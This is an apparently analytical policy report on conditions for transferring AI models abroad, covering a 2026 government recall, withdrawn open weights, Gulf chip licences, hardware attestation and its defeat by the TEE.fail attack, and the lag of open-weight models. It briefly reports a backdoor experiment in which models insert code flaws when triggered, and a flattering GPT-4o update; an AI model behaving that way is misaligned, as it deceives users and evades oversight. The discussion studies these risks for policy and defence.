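Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction. Legion dropped the case after access returned, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful. The government could therefore send a similar letter to another supplier, and a foreign customer would not know whether it was lawful.

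Export controls have not applied to published weights. Reddie attributes this to the fact that a model's distribution cannot be contained once it is public. The June order therefore applied to a hosted model with classifiers and monitoring, while anyone in the world could still download Kimi K2.7.

### Withdrawing published weights

Microsoft has twice tried to take back a model after publishing it. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it within hours. The developers apologised and said they had accidentally missed toxicity testing, a required check for offensive or harmful output, according to Android Authority (2024). They had not found a fault in the model when they withdrew it.

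Copies of the model spread within a few hours. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it. Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain* found unofficial copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, the same sites from which Microsoft had removed it, and a download link on the project's own Discord channel. OctoAI, which hosted open-weight models for customers, had put the largest version on its service almost as soon as it appeared, so people could keep using it without having a copy.

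VibeVoice, a model that turns text into long, realistic conversations between several speakers, followed in August 2025. In early September Microsoft disabled its code repository, saying people had used the tool in ways that did not fit its stated purpose. This was a stronger reason than a missed test because it concerned actual use. Microsoft also took down the larger model, but users had already copied both the model and the code, and they kept sharing them. The licence allowed this, so Microsoft had no legal way to stop them, and it had no technical way either.

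| | Fable 5 | WizardLM-2 | VibeVoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for withdrawal | Government order after a reported jailbreak | Missed safety test | Use outside the stated purpose |
| Time from release | Three days | Hours | Weeks |
| Who could use it afterwards | No customer | Anyone with a copy, or through another host | Anyone with a copy |
| How it came back | With a new classifier | Unofficial copies never went away | Unofficial copies never went away |

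Microsoft acted on WizardLM-2 faster than the American government acted on Fable 5, and still achieved much less.

### What a recall can stop

Recalling a model stops further use of it, but users keep whatever it has already produced. A criminal who obtained working attack code from Fable 5 on 10 June would still have had it on 13 June. A supplier of nuclear fuel can at least claim a right to the plutonium made from it, but nobody can return what they have learned from a model.

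A recall is therefore most useful against third-party misuse when it comes early. Neither Anthropic nor the government has reported an attack that the June recall prevented, but it did cut off defenders' access, which Axios reports hampered the cyber defences of American allies. Two days after the order took effect, more than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift it. The order also prolonged the EU cybersecurity agency's already slow negotiation over access.

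Recall counters diversion by interrupting work that depends on repeated use of the model. A state using a hosted model to plan a weapons programme over several years would lose access partway through. Recall would do much less to set back a state that had spent those years collecting the model's answers to train its own.

A supplier has leverage over a recipient only if it can cut that recipient off while still serving the others. Anthropic can normally do this by closing a single account, but the June order did not allow it. Foreign customers lost Fable 5 whether or not they had followed its terms, and so did American customers, whom the order was not meant to cover. A recipient that expects to lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct has less incentive to keep its promises.

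A supplier could take the less drastic step of using a classifier to send some requests to a weaker model, so users lose the stronger model's help with those requests only. While an investigation continued, the supplier could do this for all cybersecurity work from one country and leave its schools and hospitals with the full service.

### Faults in the model's own behaviour

Some faults appear only after release and involve no jailbreak. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and found that it had become too flattering and tended to endorse users' doubts, anger or bad decisions. The company's routine tests had not caught this. OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days, and users did not have to do anything because OpenAI hosted the model.

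A hidden fault could be more dangerous. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can behave well in most tests and still carry such a fault, but not how often one arises by accident, because the researchers planted it. Anthropic's automated assessment of Mythos 5 found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. Like any assessment, it could miss behaviour that its tests did not trigger.

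A classifier would be a poor patch for a model that quietly inserts flaws, because the model might do so in response to an ordinary request, whereas Amazon's jailbreak involved a recognisable kind of request. The supplier would probably have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier one. Users would also have to check the work the model had already done, and on a hosted service the supplier could at least tell them when they had used the faulty version.

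A recipient running the model on a disconnected on-site system would be easier to warn than the unknown users of published weights, though it might reasonably hesitate to install a replacement it could not inspect. Under either arrangement, the supplier has no dependable way to stop a faulty model that is already in use.

### Agreed grounds and notice

Recipients object that a recall can be arbitrary. After Legion dropped its lawsuit, its lawyer Diana Shutzer warned in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Just Security notes that the government did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic, which was already in dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that if withdrawing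 a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general rule, it would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

If the government believed that the public could use Fable 5 to build cyber weapons, it had a reasonable case for acting quickly, because weeks of hearings would have left the model available. On Sacks's account, officials had also tried the milder step of asking Anthropic to act. Any notice requirement would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and someone would have to check afterwards whether there had been an emergency.

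Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for much of what such a procedure would contain. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked what evidence the department relied on, whether it gave Anthropic the facts and a chance to remedy the problem, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. They also asked who decides when access can return, and by what criteria. Recipients would want to know this before signing anything, because a suspension with no stated end is hard to plan around.

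CNAS proposes graded responses, from patching the jailbreak, to restricting access to verified users, to cutting off public access. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it, so developers would know in advance whether a control might apply. Anthropic wants Congress to write the power to block unsafe models into law, with a transparent process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power and for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions days before the letter arrived.

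These proposals mainly concern the American government and American developers. A foreign health ministry that relied on Fable 5 would still learn of a recall only when the service stopped. An international agreement could also require the supplier's government to notify recipient governments, give its reasons, set a review date and keep a weaker model running in the meantime. Anthropic's customers could still use weaker models in June because Lutnick's order named only two models.

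## Chips and models placed in the Gulf states

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers outside its customers' control. In the Gulf, American companies are installing AI chips, and probably the weights of some advanced models, in the recipient states themselves. The suppliers then have to enforce their conditions in data centers on another state's territory, sometimes run by that state's own company.

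### The assurances behind Microsoft's deal with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan. According to Microsoft (2024), a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" governs their joint work on security and compliance. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which consulted both governments on the text. Each company gives security assurances to its own government, but the governments made no commitments to each other.

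The companies did not publish the safeguards at the time, though Microsoft executives described several to Reuters. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024) reports that G42 must check who uses Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese firms train AI systems with it. Microsoft can impose financial penalties for a breach and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it could pursue G42's assets in many countries without using Emirati courts. Meta had no comparable remedy against the Chinese military researchers who used Llama. But Microsoft can impose a penalty only after it discovers a breach.

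The deal's second phase might send model weights to the UAE. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in May 2024 that nobody could yet encrypt weights while the model was running, and that promising methods were at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a separate area of the data centre with restricted physical access.

By November 2025, Microsoft was using its chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others (Microsoft 2025). If the models run on those chips, as this description suggests, copies of their weights are in the country. But most safety conditions depend more on who operates the machines than on where they are. Microsoft operates these machines, so its customers there have only hosted access.

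### How an export licence carries conditions

American export law adds terms that a private contract could not. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries. The exporter must state what it wants to ship, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. An exporter that breaks the conditions risks fines, prosecution and the loss of future licences, so it has good reason to write the conditions into its contracts and check that its customers comply.

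Axios' *Scoop* (2024) describes one such licence, approved in September 2024 for a data centre in the UAE that Microsoft operates. The licence required Microsoft to deny access to personnel from countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, to anyone working for an organisation based in China, and to people on American sanctions lists. It also barred Microsoft from letting anyone use the site to train models for people from the embargoed countries. Microsoft could enforce these rules because it controlled who entered the building and who had an account.

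Officials had delayed the approval because they feared the technology would reach China. G42 tried to reassure them by promising to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and give up its investments in Chinese companies. But a fund overseen by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over those investments, which left them under his control.

BIS sometimes publishes its licence conditions in advance. In January 2026, for example, it began case-by-case review of licence applications for certain AI chips bound for China, provided that the exports meet supply, security and testing conditions (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). But the terms of the Gulf licences have mostly become public through unnamed sources and company statements.

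### From individual licences to a list of approved buyers

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments agreed on a much larger project. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, with G42 leading the consortium. The planned supply was 500,000 advanced chips a year. According to Middle East Eye, 400,000 were meant for sites managed by American firms and 100,000 for G42. Bloomberg's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reported that some American officials thought the accord's security conditions lacked detail.

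G42 received its first large approval that November. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not specify. The Middle East Institute called this a vague mandate and urged the department to publish the requirements.

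The American chips run in what G42 calls a Regulated Technology Environment, where the company says it screens staff, restricts physical and network access, logs activity and separates regulated equipment from the rest. These controls are sensible, but G42 operates them, whereas Microsoft operated the controls at its own site.

In July 2026 BIS removed the licence requirement for many Emirati buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who may now receive AI chips without a licence: UAE government agencies, including the armed forces; G42 and its subsidiary Core42; and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Everyone else in the UAE, including other state-owned companies and government contractors, still needs a licence. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it after that, they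 must "become U.S. companies" or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the quoted phrase.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the change removed the limits on Chinese customers using Emirati data centres remotely, because those limits were conditions of licences that approved buyers no longer need. General export law still forbids some military uses and knowing diversion, as Morgan Lewis notes. But liability under those rules mostly depends on what a company knew, while the 2024 licence specified in advance whom Microsoft had to keep out. Core42's chief executive disputes the criticism, calling some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

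Just Security identifies no new Emirati security commitments in return. The UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centres, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). It had also become more important to American strategy towards Iran (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE badly wanted what the United States was selling, and the United States used much of that leverage to obtain money and an ally. Most of the known conditions were meant to keep the technology away from China, and few concerned what an Emirati user might do with a dangerous model.

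Saudi Arabia did not receive the same status, so Humain still needs licences. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) notes that no other Middle Eastern state has it, not even Israel. Just Security expects the others to ask for the status, much as a looser nuclear agreement with one Gulf state gives its neighbour grounds to ask for the same terms.

### What had arrived by late 2026

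Deliveries have been much smaller than the announcements. By November 2025 Microsoft had chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s, and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. According to Just Security, G42 had received only a first batch of unstated size before the July 2026 rule. Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, published on 26 October, still described the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the initial one-gigawatt part of the Abu Dhabi campus, as "expected to operate in 2026".

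War caused some of the delay. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that planners now want to replace the single campus with smaller sites around the country, some underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan.

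### The AI Diffusion Rule and published weights

The Gulf licences cover chips, but the United States briefly planned to control weights as well, under the AI Diffusion Rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) summarises its main parts: tiers of countries with different restrictions, a programme for approved data centre operators, and controls on models above an adjustable computing threshold. The threshold started at 10^26 training operations, and companies would have needed permission to send the weights of closed models above it to many countries.

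The rule did not cover published weights, which, as Gomes observes, left most open-source development outside the controls. American export law generally exempts information that anyone can obtain, and a licence condition can bind only a named recipient. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, so any developer in the world could shrink its coverage by publishing a stronger model.

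An earlier essay in Just Security defended leaving open models out of export controls, arguing that partial limits on public information would leak and that governments should instead judge each model's risks and choose a suitable form of release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint, at least for large-scale use.

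The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. In July 2026 the official in charge of export controls told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement. Apart from the June 2026 order on Anthropic's two models, the government has mostly put its conditions on the chips and left any conditions on the weights to private contracts.

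### Encrypted weights and proof of what is running

The encryption that Smith was waiting for in 2024 is now on sale as confidential computing, which Google uses for Gemini in customers' own data centres. A supplier can use this protected hardware to control a copy of its weights in someone else's building:

1. The supplier encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the site.
2. When a server there starts, the processor and the AI chips record a fingerprint of the software they have loaded. They sign it with secret keys that the manufacturers built into them.
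3. The supplier checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with those of software it has approved. This remote proof is called attestation.
4. If everything matches, the supplier sends a decryption key that only the protected part of that machine can open.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected hardware and runs the model. If the design never stores the key, a restart requires the supplier's approval again.

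A disconnected site cannot contact the supplier, so it needs a locked key store on the premises.

The approved software can include a classifier. If the recipient removes it, the software's fingerprint changes and the supplier withholds the key. But the supplier cannot learn from attestation what people ask the model, and a recipient could still find a jailbreak that gets past the classifier.

These locks protect well against hackers and curious staff, but less well against an owner who can open the machines. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD processors. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Because the same data at the same memory address always produced the same encrypted result, they could work out secret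 keys, including one used to sign attestations. With that key, an unprotected machine can pass as a protected one. They showed that the attack also undermines Nvidia's protection, which depends on the processor.

Intel and AMD do not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. That exclusion is reasonable when a cloud company guards its own building, but not when the recipient state owns the building and needs only one successful attack to get a decrypted copy. A supplier could respond with sealed cages, cameras, its own guards and a list of the exact machines allowed to receive keys. Even with encryption, the supplier still needs something like Microsoft's vault.

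### Location checks and expiring licences

A location check is meant to show that a chip has not moved. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the round trip was at most 400 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, roughly 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, could not answer a server there in less than about 60 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer, unless someone has stolen the signing key and answers from a nearby machine.

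Nvidia announced optional software of this kind in December 2025. G42 has also said it intends to verify the location of its American chips and use cryptography to track the work they do. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. But G42 announced only a plan, and verifying location would not reveal whether a Chinese company was renting a chip over the internet, since the chip would stay where the licence required. G42's proposed tracking of use would matter more, if American officials could check the results themselves.

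With an expiring licence, the supplier issues a key or signed permission with an end date, and the protected software stops the model when that date passes. This requires a clock that the recipient cannot turn back. Expiring licences are common for ordinary software, but users often find ways around them. Researchers have proposed building the lock into AI chips, so that a chip would stop after a set amount of computing unless it received a new licence. This is still a design, and none of the published Gulf terms includes it.

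If the licence key lasted 30 days, a recipient that broke its promises could keep using the model for up to 30 days. A one-day key would cut that to one day, but a broken cable or a political quarrel could then shut down a hospital's service almost as quickly.

### Which conditions survive on site

The five conditions depend heavily on who runs the building. The middle column below assumes that the technical locks hold.

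| Condition | American company runs the Gulf site | Recipient runs the site, with the supplier's locks | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer verification | The operator checks each account | The recipient checks accounts and reports | None after download |
| Use restrictions | Contract and classifiers | Contract, and a classifier the locks keep in place | Licence text |
| Monitoring | The operator can keep full records | Whatever the recipient lets out | None |
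| Patching | At once | At the latest when the key needs renewing | Voluntary |
| Recall | At once | When the key expires | Impossible |

A supplier cannot force a distant site to install a patch, but it can press the site to do so by refusing to renew the key for the faulty version. Monitoring weakens most, because a government that insists on running its own data centre probably does so partly to keep its requests private. Customer verification also weakens, because the supplier has to trust a state-backed company to turn away customers whom the company's government may want to please.

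### Seizure by the host state

The host state could also take over a site, even one run by an American company. It could send the staff home, keep the power on and begin work on the machines. Servers left running would be the most valuable, because the keys would still be in their memory.

If a Gulf state seized the chips, the supplier would almost certainly notice. It would know which state was responsible and could refuse new keys, software updates and spare parts, while its government could impose sanctions. If the encryption held, the state would have the chips but no usable copy of the weights once the keys were gone. If the encryption failed, one state would have the model and a good reason to keep it from its rivals. An open-weight release makes the model available to every state and criminal group at once, and they face no diplomatic consequences for taking a copy.

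Seizure is worse in other respects. The stolen model might be one that its developer had judged too dangerous to publish, and the state could remove its refusals as easily as anyone can with published weights. It would also gain computing power, which a release does not provide. Suppose a site held 35,000 GB300s, each capable of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, and used them at 35 percent of full speed:

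35,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.35 ≈ 3 × 10^19 operations per second

The site could reach the Diffusion Rule's 10^26 threshold in under six weeks. It would take about nine hours to pass 10^24, the point at which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid a training run.

The UAE has little reason to try this now. It depends on the United States for defence and wants many more chips, and G42 would lose business abroad. The April 2027 deadline adds some pressure, though it would stop only new deliveries and leave the installed chips running. These deterrents would weaken once the UAE had enough chips or another supplier.

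Splitting the campus into smaller sites would protect it from missiles but make it harder to watch, because each site would need its own cages, cameras and trusted staff. According to Stan, one idea under discussion is to put the most sensitive military work inside mountains, where foreign inspectors would be least likely to get in.

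## The Kimi releases of 2026 and how long conditions keep their effect

An American supplier's conditions on a Gulf data centre can lose their effect even if every safeguard there holds, because another developer may publish the weights of a model that does the same work. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, published several strong candidates for such a model in 2026 under the name Kimi. How long the supplier's conditions matter depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

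### From K2.5 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched K2.5 on 27 January. TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K2.5 with swarm of 100 parallel agents* (2026) describes the model's main new feature, which splits a job among up to 100 AI agents working at once. By June Moonshot had reached K2.7. When Anthropic reviewed the jailbreak that led to Claude Fable 5's recall, K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5.

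K3 was a much larger model, with nearly three trillion parameters. Moonshot offered it through its own apps and API on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI conceded that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, examined K3 before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), first published on 23 July, covers two tests. In one, models had to turn 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June. But K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

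The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result applies more to small, poorly protected organisations than to a well-run bank.

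Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models, reports that seven hosting companies were offering K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights. The licence requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This requirement protects Moonshot's income but does not address misuse.

Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training and gives it 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it 55 on a general index, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Anthropic has since released Fable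 5.2. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November.

Anyone can download K3.1 Pro, but few people can run it on their own machines. At one byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes, the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep 16 such chips unmonitored, and K3.1 Pro would not fit on those even at half a byte per parameter. A small criminal group would find it easier to rent the model from a host, which could log the group's requests, but a state would have no difficulty running the model on its own chips.

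### Measuring the lag

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst could manage to those that usually take ten years' experience. It then found the closed models with about the same success rate and counted the months between release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

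The seven-month figure comes from the simulated network attack that AISI and its American counterpart later gave K3. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the closed frontier. The four-to-seven-month range therefore describes the best open model, and others can be further behind.

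AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But for someone worried about AI agents breaking into networks by themselves, the long network attack is closer to the real danger than 70 separate exercises.

The estimate is also based on how long open models took to catch up with closed models from the previous winter, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat those jumps on the same schedule. If they did, an open model would match Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, between early August and early November. K3 was well short of the leading models in July. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models too, but by October those were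 newer than Mythos Preview, so the comparison does not show whether an open model matched Mythos Preview within seven months.

Other estimates cover similar ranges but do not all measure the same thing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave four to eight months in December 2025, using outside data on general performance. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, quotes an AISI official's early-June estimate of five to seven months, made before GLM-5.2 came out. At an American congressional hearing, a policy researcher put China about seven months behind the United States, according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. That estimate compares countries, and both have open and closed models.

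On the Artificial Analysis index, by contrast, K3.1 Pro did not trail three of the leading American models. (K3's earlier score of 57.1 came from an older version of the index, so the two Kimi scores are not comparable.) The index averages many kinds of work, and Moonshot had given K3.1 Pro heavy extra training in coding and financial research while removing material about hacking, so its general score should be closer to the frontier than its cyber score. A supplier negotiating with a finance ministry might have lost its lead, while a supplier of hacking tools for defenders might still be several months ahead.

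### The arithmetic of a 24-month transfer

Suppose a supplier gives a recipient one model for 24 months and never replaces it. The conditions are unmatched for as long as nobody can download an equally capable model. The share of the term they cover is:

unmatched share = (lag − delay) / term

The delay is the time between the model's release and the recipient's first use of it. With no delay, a four-month lag covers 4 of the 24 months, or 17 percent, and a seven-month lag covers 7, or 29 percent. For the remaining 17 to 20 months, a user who dislikes the conditions can get the same ability without them.

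Delay uses up the protected period quickly. The European Union's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 about three months after its release. If a 24-month transfer began after a similar delay, only one to four months of the lead would remain, covering 4 to 17 percent of the term.

The conditions keep their effect longer if the supplier renews the recipient's access. If the recipient gets each new model at release, and each one comes out by the time open models match the last, the conditions always cover the newest four to seven months of capability. If the supplier upgrades the recipient only once a year, the recipient's newest model is ahead of open models for four to seven months of each year, or 33 to 58 percent of the time. A promise of regular upgrades is therefore worth more to both sides than a long licence for one model.

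AI cyber ability can improve a lot in four to seven months. AISI measures this ability partly by how long a task would take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task frontier models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a four-month lead can complete tasks 2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 times as long, and one with a seven-month lead can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed above this trend.

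Some conditions keep part of their value after an open model has caught up. A hospital using a hosted model still benefits when the supplier patches a fault or warns it that somebody has stolen its login. The supplier mainly loses its power over people who do not want the conditions.

### Using the lead for defence

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. They can find and repair flaws, as Project Glasswing's partners did, before attackers get a downloadable model of similar ability. Once everyone has repaired a flaw, attackers can't exploit it, even if their model finds it.

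Repairs can be slow. A power company, for example, may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it can repair its control systems. Four months may be enough to fix a browser that updates itself but not equipment that nobody has updated in years. Defenders of such equipment can use the time for simpler measures, such as disconnecting old machines from the internet or monitoring them more closely. AISI repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and use AI for defence.

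Only those with access get the preparation time. A ministry that must wait for the open model starts its repairs the same day attackers start looking for the flaws. This is a strong safety argument for quickly bringing more states into controlled transfers.

A short delay helps defenders much less in biology than in hacking. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei feared that capable models might let people quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence against it would take years in the best case. A lead of seven months would allow some stockpiling and better screening of synthetic DNA orders, but it would be too short to produce and distribute a vaccine for a threat nobody had identified. If Amodei is right, conditions on biological abilities have to hold for much longer than conditions on hacking.

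### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the difference between two quantities:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

How long a condition keeps its effect depends heavily on what tools people would have without the release. K3.1 Pro is an unusually clear example because Moonshot measured what it held back. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7 percent (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

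| Version of K3.1 Pro | Tasks solved | Change from K3 | Change from V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, with cyber data removed | 81.0% | +47.7 points | −4.7 points |
| Unpublished, without the removal | 90.5% | +57.2 points | +4.8 points |

The published model added no ability on this test compared with V4.1-Flash, and the unfiltered one would have added a little. The same release was a very large step up from Moonshot's own previous model. Both comparisons are correct, but if each developer uses its rival's latest model as the baseline, every release can look harmless while the best score among downloadable models climbs from 33 to 86 percent in about three months. Bengio and colleagues warned of this kind of accumulation.

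Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability. If that frontier includes closed models such as Mythos, the rule is loose, because Moonshot could comply while giving everyone an ability that only vetted defenders had before. Constantin reads the aim more strictly, as a promise not to extend the frontier of freely available models. The published version of K3.1 Pro meets both readings on Moonshot's test.

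The filtering also had a modest effect. It lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, and the model still far outperformed K3. One likely reason is that Moonshot built it on K3 and so could not remove what K3 had already learned. Another is the overlap between attack and defence skills that Casper and colleagues pointed to.

The harm a model can do depends on its cost as well as its ability. AISI estimated that one full run at its simulated network attack cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. An open model that adds no new abilities but costs half as much to run lets an attacker try twice as many targets on the same budget.

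A controlled transfer has a marginal risk too. If the hosted model is no better than one the recipient can download, supplying it adds almost no danger, and could even reduce the danger by drawing users away from models that nobody monitors. If the hosted model is much better, the added risk comes from jailbreaks, stolen accounts and diversion by the recipient, which the conditions are meant to limit. The supplier can also withdraw access if it has misjudged the risk, whereas a published model becomes part of the baseline for every later release.

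### The July 2026 argument over open weights

K3 set off an argument in the United States about whether to restrict open models, particularly Chinese ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted on 22 July that closed-model companies would benefit from closer scrutiny of open models. It also reported that critics, including David Sacks, warned that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which rules written for safety protect the largest companies from competitors.

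Two days later a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. On safety, they argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can inspect and adapt. They add that outsiders cannot easily see how a closed model fails, and that relying on a few closed models means one failure could affect everybody. The June recall of Fable 5, which cut off defenders along with everyone else, is good evidence for the last point. Google and OpenAI had also signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

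Amodei did not sign. In his statement of 27 July, he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. Some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models. Amodei argued that such a ban would not stop misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

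The signatories and Amodei disagree mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories assume it does, by analogy with open-source software. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants to settle the question by testing. The analogy works best where defenders can repair the weakness an attacker would exploit, such as a flaw in a program. It works poorly for biological viruses, because defenders can't fix every person's vulnerability to them the way they can patch software.

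But the same tests would restrict open models more than closed ones. If a closed model failed a test for dangerous biological knowledge, its developer could put a classifier in front of it and try again. A developer that wanted to publish the weights would have to remove the knowledge from the model or keep the model closed, so a strict test could act as a ban on the strongest open models. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open models safer, and accepts that the tests would need to be global and include China.

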